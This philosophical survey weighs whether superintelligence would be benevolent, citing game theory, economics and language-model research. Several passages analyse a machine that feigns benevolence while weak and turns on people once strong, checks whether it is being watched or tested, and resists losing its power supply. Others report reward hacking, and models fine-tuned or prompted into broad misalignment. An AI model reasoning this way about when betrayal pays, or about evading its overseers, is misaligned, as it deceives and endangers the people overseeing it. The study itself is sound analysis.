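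Pearce considers the counterexample of a sociopath who knows that his victims suffer but doesn't care. He would say that the sociopath's knowledge is incomplete, because he can describe a victim's pain and predict what it will make her do but can't represent how it feels to her. Pearce thinks most people have a milder form of the same defect. Each of us experiences the world as though it were centred on ourselves, an illusion that helped our ancestors survive. He regards this as an intellectual error, a failure to grasp an objective feature of the world, and expects a full-spectrum superintelligence to be free of it.

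The argument has some force because it explains how knowing about suffering could motivate an agent without any extra desire to be moral. If knowing what a burn feels like means feeling it, anyone who knows it will have the ordinary motive for wanting the burn to stop. But G. Gordon Worley III identifies a gap in a comment on Pearce's essay. Humans understand one another partly by using the mental machinery they use to understand themselves. A superintelligence might model people quite differently, and so could predict that someone is in pain without feeling anything.

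Another commenter defends Pearce by separating full-spectrum intelligence from causal power, arguing that an unconscious machine could take over the world but would never understand the experiences of the beings in it. Pearce allows that such a machine might fill the universe with bliss or misery without insight into what it was doing. This defense saves the claim that full understanding brings benevolence only by defining full understanding as something a dangerous machine might lack.

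Feeling someone's pain also doesn't determine what to do about it. A machine that shared a person's pain would have a reason to stop feeling it, but it could do that by curing the person, killing them painlessly, or switching off its own ability to share the feeling. Similarly, a nurse who finds a patient's distress unbearable may comfort him or leave the room.

### Finding that a goal isn't worth pursuing

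A more direct argument rests on a comparison with mathematics. To outwit humanity, a superintelligence would need to know a good deal of mathematics, including truths that cannot be learned by observation, such as that there is no largest prime number. If it can discover those truths by reasoning, it would be odd if it could never discover that happiness is worth pursuing and that paperclips are not. A fully rational mind that discovered this would change its goal.

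People who hold this view give little weight to how easily we can imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser. We can just as easily imagine a brilliant mind that is right about everything except that it rejects the theory of evolution, but nobody expects to meet one, because anyone that good at reasoning would notice the mistake. Human beings also offer some support for the view. Natural selection favoured brains that helped our ancestors reproduce, but people later used those same brains to prove theorems and to recognise that a pain is no less bad because it happens on a Tuesday.

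The comparison with evolution fails when we consider how a mind finds its mistakes. A machine that rejected evolution would make bad predictions about drug-resistant bacteria, and a false theorem would eventually lead it into a contradiction. But a machine that valued only paperclips might predict everything correctly and never contradict itself. Making its beliefs more coherent could lead it towards any of several consistent moralities, depending on where it started, and it might have no way to tell which was true. *Superintelligence 9*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, similarly suggests that high intelligence may bring many true beliefs, but not in the areas where we would like it to.

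A realist can reply that people recognise some moral truths directly, for example that agony is bad, and that a better mind would recognise more of them. This may be so, but the man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays knows exactly how much the pain will hurt and that he will be the one who feels it. If he is irrational, as Parfit thought, it is because he doesn't respond to what he knows. A superintelligence could fail in the same way, so the argument still needs either a strong form of internalism or a reason to think that a very intelligent machine would be fully rational in Parfit's sense.

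### A moral machine might not be a safe one

Even if all of these difficulties have answers and a superintelligence would discover the true morality and obey it, whether people would survive would depend on what that morality requires. Häggström points to a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) about hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total of pleasure minus suffering. If that view is true, a moral machine would have strong reasons to turn as much matter as possible into what Bostrom calls hedonium, whichever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains produce pleasure very inefficiently, so the machine would kill us all and use our atoms to make hedonium.

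Bostrom suggests a compromise in which almost all of the accessible universe becomes hedonium, except for a preserve, perhaps the Milky Way, where humans and other animals could flourish for billions of years. That would still leave a hundred billion galaxies devoted to pleasure. But a machine that strictly followed hedonistic utilitarianism would refuse, because the Milky Way could hold hedonium too. The compromise is possible only if people can choose the machine's values, and Häggström observes that they would then have to choose between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe.

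Hedonistic utilitarianism is only one candidate for the true morality. If instead every person has a right not to be killed, a machine that respected that right wouldn't turn us into hedonium, although it might still let us die out if it had no duty to help us. Pearce expects superintelligence to be benevolent, but he doesn't expect it to favour humans. He doubts that it would want meat-eating apes like us to keep our present form, and thinks it might rebuild each of us as a "blissful smart angel". Some people might welcome this, but others would regard it as a kind of death.

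The Oxford University Press essay also raises the worry that trying to make machines friendly could backfire. It argues that a machine can reliably look after people only if it understands firsthand what it is like to have goals and see them succeed or fail. Such a machine would be a rational agent, so if Kantians are right, its values would converge with those of other rational agents. It might then conclude that humans don't matter and reluctantly set them aside for some higher purpose. A less sophisticated machine, left to its own desires, might never reach that conclusion.

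Häggström is sceptical of the Moral Realism Tall Order. It would mean that the laws of nature, besides making intelligence possible, guarantee that any sufficiently intelligent being will work for what is objectively good. But he thinks people should assign it some probability, and that doing so lowers the estimated risk from AI without removing it. Suppose the chance of a superintelligence wiping out humanity is 20% if the three premises are not all true, and there is a 25% chance that they are. If a moral machine would certainly spare us, the overall risk falls to 15%. If there is instead a 10% chance that the true morality would require our extinction, the overall risk is 17.5%.

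Dung remarks that if human extinction really were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it. That may be correct, but it is hard to see how anyone could use the advice. A machine that had discovered that humanity should end would tell people so, but so might a machine that was mistaken about morality, or one that was lying in order to pursue another goal, such as turning their atoms into paperclips.

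## The view that benevolence serves an agent's other goals

A machine might treat people well because doing so helped it achieve another goal, even if it hadn't discovered any moral truth. A paperclip maximiser that depended on human miners for its steel would have a reason to pay them on time and keep the mines safe. This argument is compatible with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, since the machine can have any final goal as long as kindness is a good means to it. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of reasons people give for not worrying about AI, cites the thesis as proof that a superintelligence need not be benevolent. But the thesis is about an agent's final goals, and doesn't settle how the agent would pursue them.

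Benevolence is instrumental when an agent looks after others as a means to another goal, and intrinsic when it cares about their welfare for its own sake. For example, one hotel owner is kind to guests because she wants good reviews, and another is kind because she likes her guests. A guest might stay at both hotels for years without noticing a difference.

### Why kindness might pay

LessWrong's *Benevolence* (2012), a short encyclopedia article, lists several reasons why people cooperate without being altruists. They may expect a favour in return or want a good reputation, and they live in societies that reward cooperation and punish misbehaviour. A more intelligent agent should see these advantages more clearly. For example, it might decide not to rob a supplier because it would lose years of future deliveries.

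Biology and economics offer some support for this view. Omohundro (2009), in *Coopetition in Biology, Economics, and Artificial Intelligence*, describes how both fields have come to emphasise cooperation alongside competition. Economists call a mixture of the two *coopetition*, as when rival airlines share an airport. The online essay *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* goes much further, calling cooperation a "convergent attractor", a state that complex systems tend to settle into, and treating the paperclip maximiser as a pathological exception.

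The transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon (2010) makes a more careful case in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, a reply to a talk in which Joshua Fox argued that superintelligence does not imply benevolence. (He is not the Michael Cannon who wrote with Müller.) Lincoln Cannon agrees that engineers shouldn't count on benevolence appearing by itself, but he doubts that a superintelligence without it could last. He thinks evolutionary pressures have made humans more benevolent, and that a superintelligence too inflexible to respond to the same pressures might not survive. He also doubts that our civilisation can survive long enough to produce far more capable beings unless it becomes more benevolent first.

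This view is plausible for groups whose members can destroy one another. If a hundred countries all have nuclear weapons, each has a reason to get along with the others. But that reason doesn't protect anyone too weak to be a threat. The nuclear powers could keep the peace with one another for centuries and still mistreat an island with no army.

Lincoln Cannon also suggests that a ruthless machine might undermine its own goals. He asks whether it could succeed at winning chess games, making money or curing cancer if it destroyed the conditions that make these goals possible. A machine whose goal was to win at chess would need opponents, but it could play against other programs. The argument gives a machine reason to preserve only what its goal requires, and few goals require the survival of all eight billion people.

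### A game that two agents play many times

Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma to study the rewards of cooperation. Suppose two traders exchange sealed boxes every week, and each can send a full box or cheat by sending an empty one. The table gives one trader's payoff.

| | The other trader cooperates | The other trader cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **This trader cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **This trader cheats** | 5 | 1 |

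If two traders meet only once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. A trader who cheats gets 5 instead of 3 if the other is honest, and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. If both reason this way, they get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by being honest.

Repetition can change this. Suppose each trader cooperates until the other cheats, then cheats forever. Let w be the weight a trader gives to each round compared with the one before it. A low w may mean that the trader is impatient, or that the two may never meet again. Cooperating forever is worth 3 + 3w + 3w² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − w). Cheating brings 5 now and 1 in every later round. Cooperation therefore pays if

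$$\frac{3}{1-w} \;\ge\; 5 + \frac{w}{1-w}, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad w \;\ge\; \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5$$

At a weight of 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and cheating only 14. At 0.2, cooperating is worth 3.75 and cheating 5.25.

So two selfish agents can have good reason to treat each other well, but they won't necessarily do so. If one trader always cheats, the other does better by cheating too, so endless mutual cheating is also stable. Cooperation can also break down if both traders know which round will be the last. Neither has anything to lose by cheating in that round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The claim that cooperation is an attractor therefore needs evidence about how a system starts and how long its members expect to deal with one another.

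### What happens when one side is much stronger

The calculation assumes that each trader can reduce the other's payoff from 3 to 1. A machine with its own mines, power stations and robots would lose much less if people stopped cooperating with it. If the stronger side still gets p in each round of punishment, cooperation is worthwhile for it when w is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − p).

| Stronger side's payoff under punishment | Weight it must give to each next round |
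|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 |
| 3 or more | No weight below 1 is enough |

At 2.9, the stronger side loses only 0.1 in each round after it cheats, so it has to care almost as much about the distant future as about today for cooperation to be the better choice. At 3, it gains 5 once by cheating and then does as well as if it had never cheated, so cheating is better however patient it is.

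A larger gain from cheating has a similar effect. If people can still reduce the machine's payoff to 1, but cheating them yields 50 instead of 5, the weight must be at least 47/49, or about 0.96.

Greater intelligence can therefore work against cooperation as well as for it. A more intelligent machine is better at seeing when kindness serves its goals, but it's also better at becoming independent of people, which leaves it with less to gain from kindness. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) stress the effect that an agent much more powerful than people could have on them. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) makes the related point that the same kind of economic reasoning that favours trade can lead a machine to break into other computers and take resources "without regard for anyone else's safety".

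The instrumental value of benevolence to a machine depends on how much the machine would lose without people's cooperation. LessWrong's claim that benevolence is instrumentally valuable only while humans have roughly equal power is too strong. In the table, a patient machine still has a reason to cooperate with people who can reduce its payoff only from 3 to 2.5. Similarly, a beekeeper is far more powerful than her bees, but she looks after them because she wants honey.

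How long people would have such influence is uncertain. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describe a possible intelligence explosion, in which machines improve themselves and quickly leave human intelligence far behind. An article from the Lifeboat Foundation argues that the start would be slower, because the first machine as good as a human computer scientist would only add one more scientist to a large field. On this view, progress would speed up noticeably only when machines' total effort began to rival that of the human researchers. A slower transition would give people more time to set up rewards and punishments, but would not by itself keep them effective afterwards.

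### Would a powerful machine rob people or tax them?

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, by the economist Thompson (2025), offers a stronger version of the case for restraint. He imagines a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and needs zinc to make paperclips. People own the zinc, which the machine can buy or steal. If people can punish theft, and are better off punishing it than tolerating it, the machine will buy. Thompson then removes people's advantages in stages.

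Thompson first supposes that the machine is too strong for any government to punish but has equally strong rivals. People can then move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory. If the machine takes everything, it gets a lot once and much less afterwards, so it may prefer to take a moderate amount each year. Thompson calls the resulting competition a "market for theft".

He then removes the rivals, so that people have nowhere to go. They will still produce less if the machine takes all they make. A patient machine would therefore tax them at a rate that left them a reason to keep working, much as a sensible dictator would. In both cases, the machine holds back if

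$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{S-T}{S-s}$$

where δ is the weight it gives to the next round, S is what it gets by taking everything at once, T is its yearly takings if it skims or taxes, and s is what it gets each year after a grab. With S = 5, T = 3 and s = 1, the threshold is 0.5, the same as in the repeated game. The people need not do anything to punish the machine in the tax case, because it loses income simply by ruining them.

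In Thompson's bleakest case, the machine has only one chance to take anything. People can respond by making just enough zinc for their own use. A machine that wants more then has to pay in advance, since it can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet. It will do so if it is patient enough to wait for delivery. But in the model, the machine can only trade, steal or leave people alone. It can't force them to work, which many conquerors have done.

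Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the machine, they can't leave, and the machine is short-sighted. He expects a superintelligence to be patient, because a program with backup copies has no natural lifespan.

The argument works only if a ruined humanity is worth less to the machine than a productive one. If the machine could earn more by using people's land and energy itself, s would be greater than T and it would never be worth holding back. Patience could even lead the machine to replace people. Suppose it collects 3 a round in tax, but could pay 50 once to clear people off the land and install robots that would bring in 4 a round from then on. At a weight of 0.9, the extra income is worth 9 today, so the machine leaves people where they are. At 0.99, the extra income is worth 99, so the machine replaces them.

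Thompson can answer with the principle of comparative advantage, under which even someone who is better at everything can gain from trade. A machine might smelt zinc faster than any person, but if its time is worth far more spent designing spacecraft, it should leave the smelting to people. Trade can benefit both sides, but it doesn't guarantee people a living. When engines replaced horses, there was still some wage at which a horse was worth employing, but it didn't cover the cost of feed. The machine might also build a cheap smelting robot, and then its own time would no longer be scarce.

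Thompson also considers a machine that wants nothing people have but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people might bribe it to stop, but it's hard to see what they could offer if it wants nothing they have.

### Rivals and witnesses

A machine might also treat people well because others were watching. If it broke its promises to humans, another machine might expect it to break promises to machines too. This would give it a reason to be honest even with people who had no power over it. But other machines might not draw that conclusion, just as few people refuse to do business with a man because he kills wasps, since they don't think it shows how he treats customers. Equally powerful machines might also agree to divide up what humans own, and Thompson lists such collusion among the reasons people might have nowhere to flee.

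*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay that draws on game theory and evolutionary biology, argues that a misaligned machine would probably cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them, and would be quite unlikely to subjugate or wipe them out. The argument assumes that groups of mutually powerful agents tend to reach a balance, so it supports this forecast only if people remain powerful. A machine that ignored people might also still harm them, as a construction crew might destroy an anthill when it pours foundations.

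Uncertainty about being seen can strongly deter cheating. In the trading example, a trader who cheats once gains 2 today but loses 2 in every later round if the other notices. At a weight of 0.9, those later losses are equivalent to losing 18 today, so a one-in-nine chance of being noticed is enough to cancel the gain. At 0.99, a chance of about 1% is enough.

A machine might also doubt that it is as powerful as it seems. Suppose it thinks people can't push it below 3, but that there is a 10% chance that an unknown rival, or a developer who has staged the situation as a test, could push it down to 0. Its expected payoff under punishment is then 2.7, and it will cooperate if its weight is at least 0.87. Without this doubt, it would not cooperate at any weight. But a more intelligent machine would be better at working out whether anyone was watching. The doubt also encourages kindness only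 if the machine thinks the unknown observer would punish cruelty.

### Fox and Shulman's three routes

Fox and Carl Shulman had set out the main objections fifteen years before Thompson's paper. A machine-written abstract of their 2010 paper, *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, lists three ways intelligence might improve an agent's conduct: direct instrumental motives, enduring benevolent dispositions, and valuing human welfare for its own sake. According to the abstract, they consider each either insufficient or unlikely in a highly intelligent machine without deliberate design and certain preconditions. Lincoln Cannon's summary of Fox's talk and the LessWrong article give more of Fox's reasoning. Fox lists the article among his own works in *AI Risk*.

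An agent has **direct instrumental motives** to behave well when others can monitor, punish and reward it. Lincoln Cannon reports Fox's objection that people may be unable to do any of this to a superintelligence. Fox used our treatment of animals, particularly horses, to show that such motives give the weak little protection. Cannon replies that the animal rights movement is gaining influence. This is good evidence that the powerful sometimes protect the weak, but animals can't reward the people who campaign for them. It therefore suggests that humans can come to care about other creatures, but does little to show that kindness to the weak serves one's other goals.

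**Enduring benevolent dispositions.** An agent might do better if others could see that it wouldn't cheat them even when it could gain by doing so. According to LessWrong, people sometimes try to show that they are truly altruistic so that others will cooperate with them later. The machine that visibly changed its goal to win Alice's trust did something similar. A lasting benevolent disposition would be far more valuable to people than benevolence that depended on rewards, because a machine that acquired the disposition while weak might keep it after becoming strong.

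This argument works only if others can tell real benevolence from pretence. Suppose a weak machine will end up with 10 paperclips if people refuse to help it. With their help it will become powerful, and will end up with 400 if it stays benevolent or 1,000 if it turns on them. If people can reliably read its motives, they will help only a benevolent machine, so it has a reason to become benevolent. If they can't read its motives but help it anyway, it does best by pretending. Developers would therefore have to make the machine's motives visible, or build in benevolence themselves.

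**Valuing human welfare for its own sake.** People sometimes start helping others for selfish reasons and come to care about them. A student may volunteer at a food bank to improve her job applications and still be there ten years later because she worries about the families. LessWrong attributes the idea of this shift to Kant and describes it as unlikely in a sufficiently powerful machine because its goals would be stable.

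Lincoln Cannon calls this a weak position. As he understood the talk, Fox assumed that a superintelligence would have no competing goals, although animals and existing computer programs do. Cannon is right that a machine with mixed goals might change, but it could just as well come to care less about people as more. A shift toward caring more is likely only if something in the machine works as sympathy or habit does in the student.

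A machine might also value human welfare from the start, but Fox thought this was unlikely to happen by chance. A simple goal could lead a machine to use up things that people value. He argued that most complex goals would be no better, because humans can survive in only a very small share of the possible arrangements of the universe's atoms. Like other arguments that count possible goals, this one doesn't show that disaster is likely without evidence about how developers actually shape a machine's goals. Fox's more modest practical conclusion was that people should work carefully to engineer benevolence and not wait for it to emerge, and Lincoln Cannon fully agrees.

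### What instrumental benevolence would be worth

People benefit from instrumental benevolence every day. Most of us eat bread from bakers who want our money, and cross bridges whose builders feared a lawsuit. If a superintelligence had lasting reasons to keep people healthy and free, many might live well even though it didn't care about them.

But the machine would have those reasons to be benevolent only towards some people and only to some extent. Thompson says that even a machine that enslaved humanity might provide healthcare and education if these raised output. By the same logic, it would have no reason to give medical care to a worker who was too old or ill to produce anything, unless neglecting him made the others work less. It would also have no reason to respect people's freedom where this didn't affect production.

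Good conduct would also end when the incentives for it did, as in Bostrom's example of a machine whose only goal is to calculate decimals of pi. Even a small risk of this adds up over time. Incentives with a 1% chance of failing each year would have only about a 37% chance of lasting a century.

Instrumental benevolence could still give people time to build machines that cared about them for their own sake. People could also try to preserve the incentives for benevolence, for example by keeping control of the power supply or preventing any single machine from outgrowing all its rivals. A highly capable machine with other goals would have reasons to resist both, since each would limit what it could achieve.

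## The view that values are learned together with knowledge

Even if a capable agent could have any goal, the way a mind forms may give it certain goals along with its abilities. A child who learns to talk from her parents could learn the words without their accent, but she usually picks up both. Similarly, a machine that learned about the world from people, or by working with them, might pick up some of their values. This could happen whether or not there are moral truths, and even if kindness weren't useful to the machine. This view is about which goals are likely, so it doesn't contradict Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which is about which goals are possible. But if the view is right, a brilliant machine with a cruel or pointless goal would be hard to produce.

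### Railton's "root connection"

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests that taking the morality out of a very intelligent machine might seriously damage its general intelligence. This would happen if there is a "root connection" between learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to the moral features of a situation, such as who will get hurt. If engineers had instead added morality to a finished intelligence as a separate part, they could remove it and lose nothing else.

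Railton's evidence comes mostly from small children. A baby has to trust her eyes and ears before she has any proof that they are reliable, because she can only get that proof by using them. She also has to trust the people around her, or she would miss the experiences that teach her whom to trust. Other people are the most important part of her world, so she learns to predict what they will do. To do that, she needs to represent their wants and beliefs, even when these differ from her own. By nine months, babies can work out someone's goal from what the person does.

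A child can use the same knowledge to work out what would help or harm somebody. In their second year, children will try, without encouragement or reward, to help a stranger who is struggling with a task. Three- and four-year-olds object to an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair. Adults rarely teach these things directly, so Railton thinks children learn much of their morality as they learn about causes and other minds.

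He finds signs of the same thing in adults. In his lectures at the University of Michigan, about 80% of students say you should divert a runaway trolley from a track with five workers to a track with one. About 75% say you should not push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although this would also kill one to save five. Railton added two cases. In one, you beckon to a man so that he steps in front of the trolley and stops it, and 60% to 70% say you shouldn't. In the other, you wave five workers off the track, but a bystander also follows your gesture and steps into the trolley's path, and 70% to 90% say you should wave.

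Most students also say they would trust a roommate less if he had pushed or beckoned the man, but not if he had pulled the switch or waved. Railton suggests that the students judge an act partly by asking what kind of person would do it, which draws on their general ability to predict how people will behave. He calls these classroom polls only suggestive.

There is good reason, then, to think that moral understanding and general intelligence share many mechanisms. Dung answers Railton with his point that a superintelligence might understand morality without caring about it. This doesn't fully address Railton's claim, which is about an ability to respond to moral features as well as detect them. But Railton's evidence is much better for detecting than for responding. The need to predict people explains why a child must represent what a stranger wants, but not why the child wants the stranger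 to get it. The motive to help may come from a cooperative disposition that children have from the start. Railton himself lists default trust and cooperativeness among the starting points that a machine would need, so somebody would have to build them in.

Railton also argues that a community of manipulative people could not build up much shared knowledge, though he grants that one such person can do well for years by taking advantage of other people's trust. He compares self-driving cars that share their data with cars that each use their own data to get ahead of the others. The cars that share will learn to drive safely in many more situations.

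A machine might not need to belong to such a community, though, because it can read what people have already written. It might also form a community with copies of itself. A fleet of cars, for example, could share all its data and still protect its passengers at the expense of pedestrians. Human cooperation has similar limits. Railton notes that infants start to prefer their own group as they become more socially skilled. He therefore hopes for machines that "grow up socially" as people's partners in learning. If he is right, a machine's values would depend on both its intelligence and who it learned to cooperate with.

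### Why a mind might need values in order to think

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to real intelligence, either in animals or in language models, the systems behind chatbots. He defines values broadly, as systematic preferences. In animals, he says, these evolved together with knowledge, so an animal does not first form a neutral picture of the world and then consult a separate list of goals. A bitter taste gives an animal information about a berry and also makes the animal spit it out. A bat uses echolocation to sort its surroundings into insects to chase, obstacles to avoid and empty space to fly through.

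He thinks any intelligent system has to work in roughly this way because there are too many possibilities to consider. If a chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are

$$30^{60} \approx 4 \times 10^{88}$$

possible sequences, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world is far more complicated than chess. AI researchers call the difficulty of working out what can safely be ignored the frame problem. Heylighen's answer is that values act as filters, so that a mind only considers what matters to it.

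Language models get their filters from people. They learn by predicting the next words in an enormous amount of human writing, most of which its readers would find acceptable. Asked to complete "Killing innocent people is", a model will produce something like "morally wrong" rather than "a motor sport", because people very rarely write the latter. Heylighen applies this to the paperclip maximiser. If someone asks a language model to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, it will suggest good machines and cheap materials. He says there is no chance that it will suggest human flesh, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

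The argument from the frame problem moves from values in the broad sense to moral values. Chess programs beat every human player, although their only goal is to win. They ignore nearly all possible sequences of moves because they have a good estimate of which positions lead to a win. That estimate is a value on Heylighen's definition, but it has nothing to do with kindness. A paperclip maximiser would need an equally good sense of what matters for making paperclips. The frame problem may show that an intelligent machine needs some values, but not that they have to be human.

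Heylighen would answer that chess is a small, closed world, and that a machine obsessed with one goal would be too inflexible to cope with a larger world. That may be true, but a machine can be flexible about its means and still have a fixed goal, just as a general can give up a battle to win the war.

His point about language models is stronger because it describes how these systems actually learn. It gives a reason to expect that a machine trained on human writing will start out with a good grasp of human values, unlike one trained only on, say, video games.

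### Giving moral answers and being moved by them

A model might give moral answers because it cares about morality in some sense, or because it has learned what people usually say. An actor who plays a saint one night and a murderer the next knows what both would say, but the audience can't tell from either performance how he treats his family. One way to investigate is to ask the model to play a different character and see what changes.

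Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, instructed four language models to act evil and gave each one 2,000 ordinary questions and requests that people had put to chatbots. Another model scored the replies from 0 (harmless) to 100 (clearly evil), and the average was about 50. When the researchers gave no such instruction but showed the models eight examples of evil answers, the average was about 17. The scores are rough, because the automatic judge agreed only moderately with human raters (a correlation of about 0.6). But the instruction produced many evil answers without adding anything to what the models had learned in training. So a model can learn values and knowledge from the same texts and still use the knowledge without the values.

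Heylighen accepts part of this. He says that language models have "acquired preferences" rather than inherent values, because they have no body to keep alive and no drives of their own. Their values therefore lack the persistence of an animal's. He finds this reassuring, since a system without drives has no wish to dominate anybody. But less persistent values may also change when a user asks for something else. Heylighen agrees that developers have to train models to refuse requests for bombs or blackmail notes, and that a model might use blackmail as a step towards a harmless goal. Models may give ethical answers by default, as he claims, but people can change that default.

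### Training the same learner on different rewards

Dung thinks that to refute the orthogonality thesis, someone would have to show that a machine can't acquire certain abilities unless it has certain goals. He sees some evidence against this in reinforcement learning, or training by reward. One of the simplest versions uses this rule:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

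Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the program, and π is the probability that it takes action a in situation s. The term with the triangle is the change in θ that would make that action more likely. R is the reward that followed the action, and α sets the size of the step. After a large reward, the program becomes much more likely to do the same thing again. With this formula, the program can learn either to cure simulated patients or to infect them, depending on whether the developer gives a reward of 1 for each cure or for each infection.

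Dung concludes that a program can become excellent at earning almost any reward, as long as the rewards are not too rare to learn from. Developers can train even large, sophisticated models on something as simple as the score in a video game. Some of these systems become very skilled at a pointless trick that raises the score without playing the game properly, such as moving in circles forever.

He treats the reward as the system's final goal, using "goal" only to describe a pattern of behaviour. That may be too simple, because systems with different goals can earn the same reward, as with the cleaning robot. But the argument requires only that different rewards produce systems that are good at different things, which they clearly do.

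Dung leaves open whether this is also true of the ability to handle many kinds of difficult real-world tasks. A program rewarded for moving in circles learns to move in circles. To learn chemistry, programming and negotiation, a program would need a reward that depends on all of them. If only a few kinds of reward can produce such broad ability, broad ability limits what a machine's goals can be. For example, perhaps the only practical way to teach a machine so much is to reward it for being useful to people. Dung adds that his argument may not extend beyond reinforcement learning, since it is harder to say what goals other systems have, or whether they have any.

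Even if broad ability required a particular reward, developers might train a machine with that reward first and change its goals later. This would work only if the machine kept its abilities after the change.

### Morality inside language models

Some researchers have looked for moral knowledge inside language models. When a model processes a sentence, its network produces a pattern of activity that can be written as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A probe is a simple program trained to find the direction in this space that best separates one kind of sentence from another.

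Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained six probes, one for each category in a psychological theory of morality: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each probe learned from 32 pairs of sentences, one about a moral matter and a similar one that was neutral. He then measured the cosine similarity between the six directions:

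$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

This is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The average was 0.26 for the moral directions and 0.013 for a set of non-moral concepts that he tested in the same way. These averages correspond to angles of about 75 and 89 degrees. The six kinds of moral content therefore had something in common that the other concepts lacked, although the models had no single "moral" direction.

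This supports Heylighen's account, because the models had been trained only to predict text, not to act as helpful assistants. The pattern also appeared early in training. However, Reblitz-Richardson tested only three fairly small models from one laboratory, and he notes that the common element might be emotional intensity, not morality. A probe also shows only that information is present, not that it motivates behavior. For example, a detective's brain presumably has distinct patterns for fraud, theft and arson, but they don't make her want to commit or prevent these crimes.

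Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether models distinguish moral goodness from other kinds of goodness. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very good to very bad, such as donating a kidney or selling fake cancer medicine. They made four versions of each, with more and more grammatical mistakes. In a second set, they left the grammar unchanged and added an irrelevant object, such as a watch, that was cheap in some versions and expensive in others. Models then rated each sentence for morality and for either grammar or economic value. The table shows how strongly the two ratings were correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

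| | Morality and grammar | Morality and economic value |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings (actual prices for economic value) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.33 | 0.37 |

On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop −3.77 for grammar. It gave a sentence about paying for clean water in villages 9.29. Moral content affected the grammar ratings, but bad grammar had little effect on the moral ratings. Closed models did not confuse morality with grammar, although some, such as GPT-5.4 nano, confused morality with economic value.

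So in some models, moral value is tied to other judgements, as the view that values and knowledge go together would predict, but here the tie makes the models worse at their task. Cho and colleagues also found the direction in the models' activity that separates good actions from bad ones, and reversed the activity along it. The models' moral ratings became less accurate, but the confusion between kinds of value went away. The researchers made the same kind of change while models rated the sizes of animals, the temperatures of American states and the wetness of weather, and found no consistent effect. If Railton's root connection held in these models, one might expect damage to moral judgement to impair other judgements too. But these were simple rating tasks, and Railton's claim is about how abilities develop, so the test is far from decisive.

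### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found by accident that a small amount of bad training can change a model's behavior in many areas. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how they took models that developers had already trained to behave well and trained them further (fine-tuned them) on examples of an assistant writing code with security holes. The models went on to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The effect was largest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

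Betley's team also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for a lesson. Neither produced the effect. The insecure code in the lessons had the same kind of flaws, so the flaws alone can't explain the change. The change seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant. An assistant that provides insecure code for a lesson is helping the user, while one that provides it without mentioning the flaws is cheating a user who expects working code.

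Li and colleagues describe many follow-up experiments. Edward Turner and colleagues produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found it in models that had learned to cheat for reward during reinforcement learning. Anders Woodruff even produced it by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Anna Soligo and colleagues argued that it is easier to make a model behave badly in general than on one task only.

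These experiments are limited evidence about competence. Betley's team and Li's count an answer only if it is coherent as well as misaligned, so the retrained models had not simply broken down into nonsense. But the judge Li's team used was told to ignore whether an answer was correct, and a coherent answer can be wrong. The training examples also make it hard to tell bad values from lost skill. A model that has learned to give dangerous medical advice might still know the right advice, or it might have become worse at medicine. To find out, researchers would have to test the retrained models on problems where a harmful model would have no reason to give a wrong answer, such as ordinary mathematics.

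The results still count against a very tight link between intelligence and morality. A short course of further training made models much more harmful, but they could still understand questions and write sensible replies. If good values were as essential to intelligence as Railton suggests they might be, one would expect far more damage to these abilities. A malicious or careless developer could therefore spoil a model's values without building a new model.

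But the experiments are also evidence against the idea that a designer can set each value separately. Training models on examples about code or medicine changed how they treated people too. Someone who trained a model to lie only to one company's customers might end up with one that lied to everyone. If good conduct spreads in the same way, that could help, because developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet.

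### How far do the changes spread?

One explanation is that the model takes on a different character. It has learned from human writing that people who cheat their customers also tend to do other bad things, so it behaves like one of those people. Other researchers have found patterns of activity that seem to correspond to such a character. Soligo's team reported that different kinds of bad training push models in much the same direction.

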